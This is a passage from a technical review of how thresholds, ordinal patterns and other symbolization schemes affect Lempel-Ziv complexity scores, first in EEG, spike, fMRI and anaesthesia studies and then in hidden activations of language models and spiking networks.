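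The 10 per cent criterion may also contribute. For 1,024 samples, length normalization divides the word count by about 102. An epoch with a score of 0.5 has about 51 words, so the two counts must differ by more than five words to meet the criterion. With a score of 0.2, a difference of three words is enough. Scores are lower in NREM sleep, especially when slow waves are strong, so the same difference in word count is more likely to exceed 10 per cent. Also reporting the differences in word count would help separate this effect from skew.

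This disagreement could affect another of the study's findings. Abásolo and colleagues matched epochs from early and late recovery sleep for slow-wave activity, and found that complexity was still 12.3 per cent lower in early sleep. Among epochs with especially strong slow waves, it was 19.6 per cent lower. They used two-cluster splitting for this analysis, and the larger effect came from the kind of epoch in which the two thresholds are most likely to disagree. Epochs matched for power can still differ in skew, because a few large waves can have the same total power as many small ones. Using the median as the threshold might therefore give a different effect size. Abásolo and colleagues leave open which threshold better captures the dynamics of the signal.

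### Spike trains

The same electrodes also recorded spikes, the brief electrical pulses of individual neurons. Abásolo and colleagues divided time into 2-millisecond bins and wrote 1 if a bin contained a spike and 0 if it did not. A four-second epoch then has 2,000 symbols and needs no further threshold, although the researchers set a voltage threshold by hand to detect the spikes.

On average, complexity was lowest in NREM sleep, higher in REM sleep and highest in waking. Average firing rates were also lowest in NREM sleep and highest in waking. (One sentence in the paper's discussion describes the average relation between firing and complexity as negative, which contradicts the results section.)

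The fraction of ones, p, could produce much of this pattern on its own. A neuron that fires 5 times per second has p = 0.01, which limits the entropy rate to 0.08 bits per symbol. At 10 spikes per second, p is 0.02 and the limit is 0.14 bits. The study's length normalization does not correct for this, so complexity can rise simply because there are more spikes. Entropy or shuffle normalization would help show whether spike timing also became less predictable.

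The relation between complexity and firing rate was less consistent in individual neurons. The researchers examined 50 well-isolated neurons from six rats and sorted them into three types by spike shape. Complexity rose with firing rate for most neurons with narrow spikes, but in the other two types the relation was much weaker and sometimes negative. If complexity depended only on the number of spikes, it should rise with firing rate in every neuron that fires this rarely. The exceptions may therefore reflect spike timing, since spikes that arrive in regular bursts produce fewer words than the same number scattered at random.

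A threshold can also fail on data that are already binary, such as spike trains. The median of a sparse spike train is 0, so coding every value at or above the median as 1 turns the whole string into 1s and erases the spikes. Coding only values strictly above the median as 1 leaves the string unchanged. Two-cluster splitting does too, because the zeros and ones form the two clusters.

### A second threshold under anaesthesia

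*Recovery of consciousness and cognition after general anesthesia in humans* includes a test of the threshold in 30 healthy volunteers, who received propofol and then three hours of isoflurane at a dose high enough for surgery. The main analysis used four-second windows from 21 EEG channels and set the threshold at each channel's mean Hilbert amplitude.

Normalized complexity fell when the volunteers stopped responding to commands. By the end of isoflurane exposure, it was 0.258 below the waking baseline (95% confidence interval 0.231 to 0.285). It returned to baseline in the last two minutes before they responded again. The changes between states were similar in a supplementary analysis with a different threshold.

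This is good evidence that the drop does not depend on one exact threshold. But the word "similar" gives little information about whether the size of the drop changed, and two features of the analysis make agreement more likely. First, the researchers normalized each score by shuffling every channel separately, which corrects for most of the change in the score that occurs when a threshold alters the fraction of ones.

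Second, the researchers avoided burst suppression, a pattern seen in deep anaesthesia. Six volunteers showed it at the end of the isoflurane period, so the researchers used continuous stretches from nearby times instead. This was sensible for their purpose, but mean and median amplitude thresholds should give the most different results during burst suppression. The result therefore supports the drop in continuous EEG but may not extend to the deepest anaesthesia.

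### Mean, median and tertiles in fMRI

Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity by several seconds. *Entropy measures as indicators of connectivity paths in the human brain* uses fMRI recordings of 360 cortical regions, with each region's mean as the main threshold. The paper's argument for the mean is that regions differ in how long they stay above their baseline. A median threshold would remove this difference by making half the symbols ones in every region.

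The researchers repeated the analysis with the median and with tertiles. Participants were awake and performed four tasks: moving parts of the body, remembering pictures, matching faces or shapes, and listening to stories or solving arithmetic problems. The results therefore concern differences between regions during tasks and do not show how the threshold would affect a comparison of waking with sleep or anaesthesia.

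The reported correlations are also not correlations between Lempel-Ziv scores. The calculation has several steps:

1. Calculate the length-normalized Lempel-Ziv score h for each region.
2. Cut the string into blocks of M symbols, shuffle the blocks, and measure how much h rises. Repeat this for several values of M and add up the increases. The sum, E, is higher when the string has more structure for the shuffling to destroy.
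3. Average h and E across participants, plot E against h for all regions, and fit a straight line.
4. Take each region's residual, which is its vertical distance from the line.

A positive residual means that a region has more structure than expected from its h. The next table compares the residuals under the mean threshold with those under the other two schemes. The last four rows give the number of regions of particular interest whose residuals kept the same sign.

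| | Median | Tertiles |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with residuals under the mean, range across tasks | 0.86–0.93 | 0.62–0.79 |
| Motor and sensory regions, movement task | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Visual regions, movement task | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Visual and face regions, face-matching task | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Attention regions, face-matching task | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The overall pattern is stable, especially between mean and median, but results for individual regions are less so. According to one passage of the supplement, every active region's residual kept its sign under the median, but by the supplement's own counts, 4 of these 33 did not. Three of the four were motor and sensory regions in the movement task, whose positive residuals are interpreted in the paper as a sign of precisely coordinated movement. Such changes are compatible with a high correlation across 360 regions, because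 a small shift can change the sign of a residual close to zero.

The correlations may be lower for tertiles because tertiles keep different information than a single threshold does, or because they need more data and fMRI runs are short. The paper emphasizes the lack of data. Comparing tertile results from two runs of the same task would help separate these causes. If the two runs agreed no better than tertile results agree with those from the mean threshold, sampling error could explain most of the disagreement.

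The researchers also compared h with spectral entropy, which measures how evenly a signal's power spreads across frequencies and needs no threshold. The two were linearly related across regions in every task. The researchers took this as evidence that the mean threshold preserves the relevant dynamics. The linear relation also suggests that the power spectrum alone would rank the regions in much the same way.

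### Single and moving medians in schizophrenia

Changing the scheme can have a larger effect when it also changes which frequencies determine the symbols. In the schizophrenia study described earlier, Ibáñez-Molina and colleagues applied single and moving medians to EEG recorded at rest and while participants named 80 pictures.

Complexity averaged over all brain regions and both conditions did not differ significantly between patients and healthy people under any of the thresholds. The researchers then divided the scalp into seven regions and tested whether the proportion of people whose complexity rose from rest to the naming task differed between the groups.

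| Threshold | Regions with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Single median | Middle frontal, right frontal |
| Moving median, above about 10 Hz | Central, right temporal-parietal, parietal-occipital |
| Moving median, about 5–8 Hz | None |

No region appears in more than one row. A researcher who used only the single median would look for an explanation in the frontal regions, while one who used only the fast moving medians would look in regions further back in the brain.

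However, the maps differ less than they appear to in the list. With the fast moving medians, the right frontal region just missed significance (p = 0.06). With 21 tests in all, about one would fall below 0.05 by chance if the groups did not differ. The moving-median results may also depend on how samples equal to the median are coded. Such ties are common in the shortest windows because the EEG was sampled 1,000 times per second but contained nothing above 30 Hz.

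Ibáñez-Molina and colleagues also cite a 2015 study of depression by Kalev and colleagues that had a similar outcome. Using a single median as the threshold did not distinguish patients from healthy people, but using moving medians revealed a difference at high frequencies.

### Median strings and ordinal patterns in brain-injured patients

*EEG complexity correlates with residual consciousness level of disorders of consciousness* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) compared a median threshold with ordinal patterns of three successive samples. The recordings came from 25 patients, 14 minimally conscious and 11 in a vegetative state. Each patient contributed 25 ten-second epochs from 62 electrodes, at 500 samples per second. The researchers used the same Lempel-Ziv algorithm for both encodings.

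| | Median threshold | Ordinal patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy controls | 0.395 ± 0.037 | 0.913 ± 0.027 |
| Minimally conscious patients | 0.269 ± 0.064 | 0.857 ± 0.036 |
| Vegetative patients | 0.212 ± 0.042 | 0.806 ± 0.039 |
| Correlation with behavioural score in patients | 0.24 (p = 0.25) | 0.54 (p = 0.005) |

The behavioural score comes from the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, a standard test of responses such as following objects or obeying commands. Both encodings put the three groups in the same order, and both separated healthy people from minimally conscious patients. When averaged over all electrodes, only ordinal patterns showed a significant difference between minimally conscious and vegetative patients (p = 0.001, compared with 0.355 for the median), although the abstract gives the impression that both encodings separated all three groups. At single electrodes, both showed some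 differences between the two patient groups, but ordinal patterns showed more.

These p-values make the two encodings look more different than the group averages do. Ordinal patterns separate the patient groups better, but the median is still informative. Minimally conscious patients scored 27 per cent higher than vegetative patients with the median and only 6 per cent higher with ordinal patterns, but scores also vary much more from patient to patient with the median. If the ± values are standard deviations, the gap between the groups is about 1.0 pooled standard deviations with the median and 1.4 with ordinal patterns.

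The correlations with behaviour are uncertain too. With 25 patients, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the correlation of 0.24 runs from about −0.17 to 0.58, which includes the 0.54 found with ordinal patterns. A larger sample would be needed to show that one encoding correlates more strongly with behaviour than the other.

Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage to small, fast variations that a median threshold misses. A pattern of three successive samples covers only 4 milliseconds, so it responds mainly to the fastest activity left in the signal. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison changes both the alphabet size and the frequencies that most affect the result. A binary string that records whether the signal rises or falls would also be sensitive mainly to fast activity. If it did as well as ordinal patterns, the extra symbols would not be the reason for the improvement.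 Any muscle activity left after cleaning would affect the ordinal and rise-or-fall encodings more than a median string.

The absolute scores for ordinal patterns are hard to interpret. White noise can reach only 0.58 in a very long string of three-sample patterns, yet the healthy controls averaged 0.913. Scores are somewhat higher for short strings, but probably by no more than half at about 5,000 symbols. The program may therefore have used a different scale from the printed formula. This would not necessarily affect the comparison between groups, since every epoch had the same length.

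### Ordinal patterns in sleep and anaesthesia

Two studies of sleep and anaesthesia compare Lempel-Ziv complexity with permutation entropy on the same EEG. Permutation entropy doesn't depend on the order in which the patterns occur, so the two measures differ in the statistic as well as the symbols.

In *Neural complexity is a common denominator of human consciousness across diverse regimes*, Frohlich, Chiang and colleagues (2022) analysed 43 recordings from 34 children with Angelman syndrome, both awake and in NREM sleep. They put all the measures on a common scale and estimated how much each changed between the two states. They also tried another compression algorithm, context tree weighting, on a string produced with the same kind of median threshold.

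| Measure | Size of the contrast between waking and NREM sleep |
|---|---|
| Lempel-Ziv complexity, median threshold | 0.42 |
| Context tree weighting, median threshold | 0.44 |
| Permutation entropy, delay of 8 ms | 1.09 |
| Permutation entropy, delay of 16 ms | 0.68 |
| Permutation entropy, delay of 32 ms | 0.57 |
| Permutation entropy, delay of 64 ms | 1.56 |
| Permutation entropy, delay of 128 ms | 0.03 |

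Changing the compression algorithm while keeping the median threshold made almost no difference. Ordinal patterns gave a larger contrast at four of the five delays, which suggests that the choice of symbols matters more than the compression algorithm. This evidence is indirect because the median-threshold and ordinal-pattern measures also used different sampling rates and window lengths.

The table also shows that doubling the delay from 64 to 128 milliseconds almost entirely removed the contrast. At the longest delay, the patterns mainly reflect activity between 1 and 2.5 Hz. The children's large slow waves persist in both states, so activity in this range may change little between them. A paper that reports an "ordinal" result without the delay omits a setting that can determine whether a contrast appears.

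Frohlich and colleagues used moving medians in their 2020 study of Angelman syndrome because a single median favours slow activity. But the moving medians separated waking from sleep best between 1 and 4 Hz, so the researchers reasoned that the single median's bias might help, and returned to a single median in 2022. This argument is reasonable, although the 2022 study did not test it by computing Lempel-Ziv complexity both ways.

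The isoflurane study measured both permutation entropy and Lempel-Ziv complexity with an amplitude threshold. Lempel-Ziv complexity and frontal permutation entropy both fell when the volunteers lost consciousness. Permutation entropy over the back of the head did not change significantly until later, when the volunteers were under isoflurane. Just before recovery, frontal permutation entropy was slightly above its waking baseline, while Lempel-Ziv complexity had only returned to baseline. The measures agree during deep anaesthesia but differ during the transitions. Part of this difference may come from the choice of channels, since Lempel-Ziv complexity was calculated from all 21 together and permutation entropy separately for the front and back.

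### Remaining gaps

Changing the scheme did not reverse a contrast between states of consciousness in any of these comparisons. Deleting repeated labels did reverse the contrast in the microstate sequences described earlier, but that is a much larger change than moving a threshold from the median to the mean.

The most important missing comparison is between voltage and Hilbert amplitude. Both are common in research on consciousness, but none of these studies thresholded both in the same recordings of waking, sleep or anaesthesia. None compared a single median with a moving median across those states, or amplitude bins with a binary threshold. For recordings with many channels, none compared joint symbols with a combined binary string.

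Another gap in these comparisons is the effect of the significance threshold. Comolatti and colleagues ran PCI and PCI-ST on the same sessions, but PCI-ST replaces both the threshold and the Lempel-Ziv count, so their comparison does not isolate the threshold's effect. A more specific test would apply several thresholds to the same averaged responses and keep the rest of the PCI calculation unchanged.

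None of these comparisons used psychedelic drugs either. The rise in complexity under psilocybin became much weaker after surrogate normalization (see the section on normalization). Since that result depends so strongly on the normalization, it may also depend on the threshold, and the agreement between schemes found under anaesthesia may not hold for psychedelics.

| Schemes compared | Data | Effect on the contrast | Effect on absolute values |
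|---|---|---|---|
| Median and two-cluster | 11 rats in waking, NREM and REM sleep | Almost none on state averages | Differences above 10% in 16.8% of NREM epochs |
| Mean Hilbert amplitude and another threshold | 30 volunteers under isoflurane | Similar changes between states | Unclear |
| Mean and median | fMRI during four tasks | Residuals correlate at 0.86–0.93, but some regions change sign | Small shifts |
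| Mean and tertiles | fMRI during four tasks | Residuals correlate at 0.62–0.79, and some regions change sign | Not comparable, because the alphabets differ |
| Single and moving medians | 18 patients with schizophrenia and 17 healthy people | Significant differences appear in other brain regions | Several scores instead of one |
| Median and ordinal patterns | 25 patients with disorders of consciousness | Gap between patient groups grows from about 1.0 to 1.4 standard deviations | Minimally conscious patients score 0.269 and 0.857 |
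| Median Lempel-Ziv and permutation entropy | 34 children with Angelman syndrome | From 0.42 to between 0.03 and 1.56, depending on the delay | Not comparable, because the statistics differ |
| Microstates with and without repeated labels | 19 healthy people in waking and NREM sleep | Reversed | Without repeats, waking is close to the maximum |

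## Continuous activations in artificial networks

An artificial neural network has units arranged in layers. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through an activation function. The result for one input or time step is the unit's activation. Activations in the layers between the input and output layers are called hidden activations. Like voltages, they must be converted to symbols before LZ76 can parse them.

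Many current language models use smooth activation functions. GPT-2 uses GELU, which multiplies a unit's input x by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. The Llama models use SiLU, which multiplies x by 1/(1 + e^−x). GELU turns an input of 2 into 1.95 and an input of −1 into −0.16, while SiLU turns them into 1.76 and −0.27. Exact zeros are therefore rare, unlike with ReLU (see the next section).

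Language models are usually transformers, which process text as tokens (words or parts of words). For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each block of layers takes this list as input and adds its output to it. *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction* (Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2025) describes the residual stream as a transformer's main pathway.

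"Hidden activations" can refer to the residual stream, the output of a single layer, or the output after the final normalization. Some software also counts the input as layer 0, so two researchers who both record "layer 12" may be one layer apart. *I analyzed hidden-state dynamics across 7 open-weight LLMs*, a discussion thread on the Hugging Face forum, includes a useful checklist.

### What replaces time

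An EEG channel is already a sequence in time. For a network, researchers have to choose the sequence, and there are four main options.

The steps of a recurrent network are the closest equivalent to time in a brain. At each step, the network updates its hidden state from the previous state and the new input, so earlier activity can directly affect later activity.

With **tokens** as the time axis, each unit has one value for every token that a language model reads or writes. *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (Ugail and Howard, 2026) uses generated tokens this way. The order of the tokens is meaningful because each one depends on those before it, but the activations also depend heavily on the text. If a model writes "hello" 256 times, its activations will probably repeat too, and a low complexity score would add little to what the text already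 shows.

A sequence taken across layers has one value for each stage of processing a single token. *Exploring Similarity between Neural and LLM Trajectories in Language Processing* (2025) treats the states from the input to the last layer as a trajectory and compares it with EEG. Treating layers as a sequence makes some sense for the residual stream, where position 17 in one block carries over to position 17 in the next, but less for the units inside each block, because unit 17 in one block has no particular connection to unit 17 in another.

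**A list of inputs** gives one value per unit for each image or prompt. If the network processes each input separately, the list has no natural order. Suppose a unit's activations for 16 images are the invented series from the first section, and the threshold is 5. Rearranging the images gives different word counts:

| Order of the images | String | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0001101001000101 | 6 |
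| Another arbitrary order | 0010100010011001 | 5 |
| Low activations first | 0000000000111111 | 3 |

Every row uses the same network, images and activations, so a dataset sorted by category could give a much lower score than the same dataset in random order.

Random order does not solve the problem, because if the inputs are independent and the network has no memory, each symbol is an independent draw and the entropy rate is H(p). With a median threshold, any single unit scores about 1 over a long list of inputs, whether or not the network has been trained. A combined string from many units can still show that some units duplicate others, but it cannot show how activity develops over time.

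A fixed order at least makes scores comparable between networks. *Model selection in hybrid quantum neural networks* (2026) applies Lempel-Ziv complexity to a model's outputs and notes that this requires associating a string with the model. It considers only models with a single binary output, so it needs no threshold, but the order of the symbols must still be chosen.

### How much data there is

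Most of these sequences are short compared with EEG sequences. The next table uses GPT-2-medium, which has 24 blocks, and a recurrent network that runs for 32 steps. The last two columns give the reference count n / log2 n and how much one extra word changes the length-normalized score.

| Source of the string | Symbols | Reference count | Effect of one word |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position across the input and 24 blocks | 25 | 5.4 | 0.19 |
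| One recurrent unit, 32 steps | 32 | 6.4 | 0.16 |
| One unit, 256 tokens | 256 | 32 | 0.03 |
| One EEG channel, 10 seconds at 250 Hz | 2,500 | 221 | 0.005 |
| 128 units, 256 tokens | 32,768 | 2,185 | 0.0005 |
| 25 EEG channels, 10 seconds at 250 Hz | 62,500 | 3,923 | 0.0003 |

Combining 128 units brings the string closer to the length of the EEG string, but it still covers only 256 moments, compared with 2,500 for the EEG string. Joint symbols would be a particularly poor choice here, because 128 binary units have 2^128 possible patterns, and almost none would recur in 256 tokens.

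Longer texts would help, and current models can write thousands of tokens. But a long text may change subject, which makes it harder to treat the activations as stationary.

### Median and mean thresholds

A median or mean threshold is easy to compute for any of these sequences. The difficulty is deciding what a 1 means.

A threshold of zero has a clear meaning immediately after GELU or SiLU. Both functions preserve the sign of their input, so a positive activation means that the unit's weighted inputs added up to more than zero. The meaning is less clear in the Llama models, which multiply SiLU's output by a second number that can be positive or negative. The median and mean generally differ from zero, so when either is the threshold, a 1 only means that the activation is high for that unit.

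In the residual stream, even whether a number is above or below zero has no fixed meaning. If we treat the list of numbers as a point in a space with many dimensions, rotate it, and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, the numbers change but the network computes exactly the same outputs. This works for any rotation in models with RMSNorm, which divides the list by its overall size, once its learned scaling factors are moved into the neighbouring weights.

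A rotation can change the complexity considerably. Suppose the value A at one position in the stream alternates between 3 and −3, and a coin toss decides whether the value B at another position is 1 or −1. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2. Because A is always larger in magnitude than B, both new values have the same sign as A.

| | First string | Second string | Average length-normalized limit |
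|---|---|---|---|
| Before rotation | Regular | Random | 0.5 |
| After rotation | Regular | Regular | 0 |

The random values are still in the stream, and later layers can still use them, but the threshold no longer picks them up.

Principal components avoid this particular problem. They are the directions in which the activations vary most, so they rotate with the data. Their values stay the same except for a possible change of sign, which swaps zeros and ones without changing the LZ76 count (if there are no ties). However, the directions with the most variance are not necessarily the ones that affect the network's output most.

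A fixed threshold can also classify activations differently when only their scale changes. *Neural Activation Patterns Across Language Model Architectures* (2026) counts hidden activations between −0.01 and 0.01 as near zero and applies this limit to different language models. But if a model normalizes the residual stream before each use, multiplying everything in the stream by ten leaves the output practically unchanged, while a value of 0.005 becomes 0.05 and no longer counts as near zero. Median and mean thresholds scale with the activations, so they do not have this problem.

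Researchers can also train a second network to produce the binary code. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) does this with hidden states and uses the codes to estimate entropy. In one test, the researchers gave Llama 3.2-1B random sequences made from two tokens, so a sequence of r tokens contained r bits. The estimates from layer 12 were consistent with this limit. But the true entropy of the hidden states could be lower than r bits, so the researchers regard this test only as a complement to their tests on synthetic data. Researchers using a learned code must choose how to train the second network instead of choosing a threshold.

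### The Hilbert amplitude

The Hilbert amplitude requires an ordered and evenly sampled signal, and it is easiest to interpret if the signal oscillates. A list of unrelated images has no meaningful order. Layers are ordered, but 25 values are too few for useful filtering. Tokens are the most plausible choice, although they are evenly sampled only in the sense that each token gives one value, and a token may be a whole word, part of a word or a comma.

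Ugail and Howard used GPT-2-medium, a 2019 language model with 345 million parameters, to generate 256 tokens per trial. They recorded 32 randomly chosen positions from each of blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10, for a total of 128 channels. They then z-scored each channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so a threshold at zero is the same as a threshold at the mean of the channel's original values.

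Ugail and Howard did not compute Lempel-Ziv complexity, though they mention it as an alternative. Instead, they combined two other measures:

1. A measure of long-range correlation, based on how the size of a channel's fluctuations grows with the length of the window.
2. Metastability, which measures how much the agreement between channels varies. They filtered each channel to 0.05–0.15 cycles per token, used the Hilbert transform to find its phase, and calculated how closely the phases agreed at each token. Metastability is the standard deviation of this agreement over the 256 tokens.

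They compared five conditions, with 15 trials in each:

| Condition | Metastability | Combined index |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that call for reasoning | 0.041 | 0.411 |
| The same kind of prompt, with very random choice of tokens | 0.040 | −0.194 |
| Instructions to repeat a word or phrase | 0.039 | −0.575 |
| Reasoning prompts, part of the last four blocks removed | 0.039 | 0.167 |
| Reasoning prompts, noise in the weights of the last four blocks | 0.040 | 0.191 |

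Of the four reported comparisons, only the one between reasoning and very random token choice was significant after correction for multiple tests. The effect sizes are uncertain because the published statistics are inconsistent. For reasoning versus repetition, the means and standard errors imply a t-value of about 7.9, but the reported value is 2.48.

The metastability values are also close to what unrelated channels would give. If N phases are independent and random, the standard deviation of their agreement is about

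√((1 − π/4) / N)

which is 0.041 for 128 channels. The phases may therefore not have been coordinated at all. Comparing the recordings with phase-randomized surrogates would help settle this.

Narrow filtering makes any signal look like an oscillation, including white noise, so a smooth curve after filtering is not evidence of a rhythm. The narrow band also limits what a threshold on the amplitude could show. One cycle takes 7 to 20 tokens, so the squared amplitude cannot fluctuate faster than 0.1 cycles per token. Over 256 tokens, a binary string made from the amplitude could change at most about 51 times, and the Lempel-Ziv count would depend on those very few changes.

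Differences in the generated text also complicate the comparison. The damage was in blocks 20 to 23, but the recordings came from blocks 1 to 10. A transformer passes information only from earlier blocks to later ones, so the damage could affect the recorded blocks only by changing which tokens the model wrote. If the researchers had given the damaged and intact models the same text, the recordings would have been identical.

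### Significance thresholds without noise

A significance threshold compares a response with the variation before the stimulus, but most artificial networks have no such variation. If the weights and input stay the same and nothing in the network is random, every run gives the same activations apart from rounding errors. The threshold from the section on baseline tests, z · σ/√n, is then zero.

With a threshold of zero, any change counts as significant. Smooth activation functions pass on even tiny changes, so slightly perturbing one unit would cause almost every unit downstream to be coded as 1. A matrix of only ones has zero entropy, which makes PCI undefined.

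Researchers could introduce variation in several ways, but each changes what "significant" means:

| Source of variation | A significant response is larger than | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the activations | The added noise | The researcher's choice of noise level sets the threshold |
| Different wordings of the prompt | The effect of rewording | Tokens at the same position may no longer correspond |
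| Random choice of generated tokens | The differences between possible answers | The texts diverge, so the variation grows with each token |
| Networks trained from different random starting weights | The differences between trained networks | Unit 17 in one network has no counterpart in another |

With added noise, for example, making the noise ten times as strong raises the threshold tenfold, even if the network's response barely changes.

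Because the network has no noise, a researcher can measure the exact effect of a stimulus by running the network with and without it, keeping the text and any random numbers the same, and subtracting the activations. There is no need to average hundreds of trials or test whether the effect exists. It would make more sense to set the threshold by how much a change matters, such as the smallest change that noticeably affects the output.

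### Two applications of PCI

In the master's thesis *Internal representations analysis in spiking neural networks* (University of São Paulo), Sant'Ana (2024) applied PCI to a spiking neural network. Each unit builds up a potential from its inputs and emits a 1 when the potential reaches a firing threshold, and a 0 otherwise. The activity is already binary, so a 1 in the matrix marks a spike instead of the significant response it marks in the original PCI.

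The network had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 300 units and ten outputs. Sant'Ana trained it to recognize handwritten digits. Instead of applying a magnetic pulse, he showed it sequences of images in which the digit changed about every 25 steps.

PCI in both hidden layers was higher towards the end of training. In the second layer it rose steadily from zero, but in the first it rose early, dipped, and then rose again. Sant'Ana also dimmed the images to simulate "anaesthesia", a model he describes as simplistic. PCI was lower for dimmer images. In the first layer, it began to rise steadily at about 35 per cent of full brightness, where the network also began to recognize digits.

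PCI can change with training and input strength, but the number of spikes may explain part of these results. A dim image gives the units less input, so they probably spike less often, and a silent layer has almost no patterns to count. Reporting the fraction of ones for each condition would help separate the amount of activity from its complexity. Comparing the switching images with a sequence that never switches would also help, because the spikes in the matrix include the network's ordinary response to each image.

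In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) applied a PCI-like score to small networks that control an agent in a simulated grid. Some had a "workspace", a shared memory with four slots of 16 numbers each, modelled on the theory that consciousness involves broadcasting information throughout the brain. Phua injected a pulse of noise, recorded the states that followed, binarized them, and measured their compressed size.

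| Network | Score (mean ± standard deviation, 20 training runs) |
|---|---|
| No memory | 0.84 ± 0.18 |
| Recurrent | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| With workspace | 0.33 ± 0.02 |

If PCI measured integration in artificial networks as it does in the brain, the workspace should have raised the score. Phua suggests that the workspace instead made the activity more redundant, and that disorganized activity raised the other networks' scores. He warns against applying such measures to artificial systems without checking them first.

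The symbolization could also have contributed to the low score. Phua does not specify the threshold, or which states he recorded in the two networks without a workspace. The slots keep their contents until something overwrites them, and in a similar task with 32 steps they rarely all filled up. Values that stay constant for most of a trial give highly repetitive strings under almost any threshold. The low score might therefore reflect how the memory works rather than how the network responds to noise. Repeating the analysis with several thresholds, and without the empty slots, would be a simple way to test this.

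Other recent work applies Lempel-Ziv complexity to a network's output. *Accuracy-Efficiency Trade-Offs in Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), for example, uses a spiking network to convert binary sequences of 1,024 symbols into spikes and back, then classifies the sequences by the complexity of the output. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare different thresholds on the same hidden activations.

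### Ordinal patterns

Ordinal patterns need fewer assumptions than the other schemes. They work for recurrent steps and tokens without a threshold, a baseline or an oscillation.

Ordinal patterns still depend on a meaningful order, so they do not help with a list of unrelated inputs. Rotating the residual stream also changes them. Because a network has almost no measurement noise, a difference of 0.000001 between two activations can be real but have no effect on the output, and ordinal patterns treat it the same as a difference of 10.

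Short sequences limit how long the patterns can usefully be. With 256 tokens, patterns of three samples give 254 symbols, so each of the six possible patterns occurs about 42 times on average. Patterns of five samples give 252 symbols, but there are 120 possible patterns, so each occurs about twice on average.

### An earlier dispute about binning

A dispute over how networks learn shows how much discretization can matter. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby argued that networks learn in two phases, first gaining information about the correct answers and then compressing their inputs by discarding irrelevant details. Their evidence came from small networks whose activations they sorted into equal-width bins.

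The bins were necessary because, if a network is deterministic and every input gives a slightly different activation, the activations identify the input perfectly. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, they carry log2 4096 = 12 bits about the input throughout training. Compression can appear only if different activations fall into the same bin.

Whether binning can distinguish a unit's responses to different images depends on the activation function. These units used a function that levels off at −1 and 1, such as tanh. Suppose training increases the inputs to one unit, so that three images give it inputs of 2, 3 and 4. The outputs of tanh are 0.964, 0.995 and 0.999. With 30 equal bins between −1 and 1, all three outputs fall into the top bin, so they become identical. ReLU would output 2, 3 and 4, which bins of the same width would keep separate.

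In 2018, Andrew Saxe and colleagues reported that the compression phase generally disappeared with ReLU. They attributed the compression mainly to binning combined with an activation function that levels off, and they found that networks could perform well on new data without compressing. Later work partly supported the original observation. In 2019, Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues added noise to the networks so that the information was well defined. They concluded that the binned measurements had actually detected clustering, in which inputs from the same category produce increasingly similar activations.

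The binned values reflected clustering, a real change in the network, rather than the loss of information they seemed to show. Lempel-Ziv complexity could be misread in the same way. If a fixed threshold gives fewer distinct patterns after training, the network may have become more regular, or its activations may have moved away from the threshold.

### No known states to test against

Researchers can test a scheme for brain signals on states they already know are different, but artificial networks have no agreed equivalent. A person is awake or under anaesthesia, and can often report afterwards whether they were conscious. The PCI cutoff, for example, came from people who could give such reports.

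This affects theories as well as measurements. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025) argues that our confidence in applying a theory of consciousness to machines depends on how well it has been confirmed in humans. But even a well-confirmed theory would not show which threshold to use on a residual stream. Models of the brain are easier to validate. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* first studied a simulated PCI in a whole-brain model, and could then check its conclusions against human recordings.

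When the correct answer is unknown, it is easy to choose a scheme because it gives an appealing result. Phua expected that a workspace might raise complexity but found that it lowered complexity. Another threshold might have given a different order, and there would have been no independent way to decide which was right.

Inputs of known complexity offer a partial solution. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026) gives language models periodic or chaotic series of numbers, including the logistic map. It describes each series by the entropy of its values, which is log2 p bits for a series that cycles through p different values. The entropy rate would be a better reference for Lempel-Ziv complexity. A cycle of eight values has an entropy of 3 bits, but its entropy rate is zero because each value is predictable from the one before. The study's internal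 measure also changed with context length in ways that the input's entropy did not explain, so a score for the hidden activations need not match the complexity of the input.

Herrmann and colleagues used tasks of known complexity. They generated sequences from small random machines, each with a set of states and arrows between them. Following an arrow produces a token. The complexity of a machine is the number of bits needed to describe it:

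log2 (number of ways to choose v tokens from V) + m (2 log2 n + log2 v)

Here n is the number of states, m the number of arrows, and v the number of tokens the machine uses from a vocabulary of V. A machine with four states, eight arrows and four tokens from a vocabulary of eight needs about 54 bits.

Their measure uses no symbols or threshold. They added a layer that compresses each hidden state and predicts it from earlier ones, then measured how much new information each state contained. Across 1,000 unfamiliar machines, the amount of new information was higher for more complex machines, with a correlation of 0.37 after controlling for how hard the tokens themselves were to predict. The correlation is modest, but the reference value, the machine's complexity, does not depend on the network or the measure.

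Their results also suggest that Lempel-Ziv complexity might not be the right measure for some questions. When the input was completely random, the hidden states contained little new information, because there was no pattern for the network to learn. But if a thresholded string from the same network followed the randomness of the input, its Lempel-Ziv complexity would be close to the maximum.

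## Sparse ReLU activations

ReLU returns a unit's input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its outputs therefore have a natural boundary between off and on, which voltages and smooth activations lack. They also differ from EEG in ways that cause problems for the usual thresholds. Many outputs are exactly zero and none are negative, so ties are common and the distribution is strongly skewed, with a tail of positive values. Some units output zero for every input in the dataset.

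Zeros can make up most of the data. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured activations in the feed-forward layers of Nemotron-H, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Feed-forward layers are the part of each block that processes tokens one at a time. On average, 92.7 per cent of the activations were zero, and the share was at least 91.8 per cent in each of 256 batches of text.

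### A unit that is zero on 90 per cent of inputs

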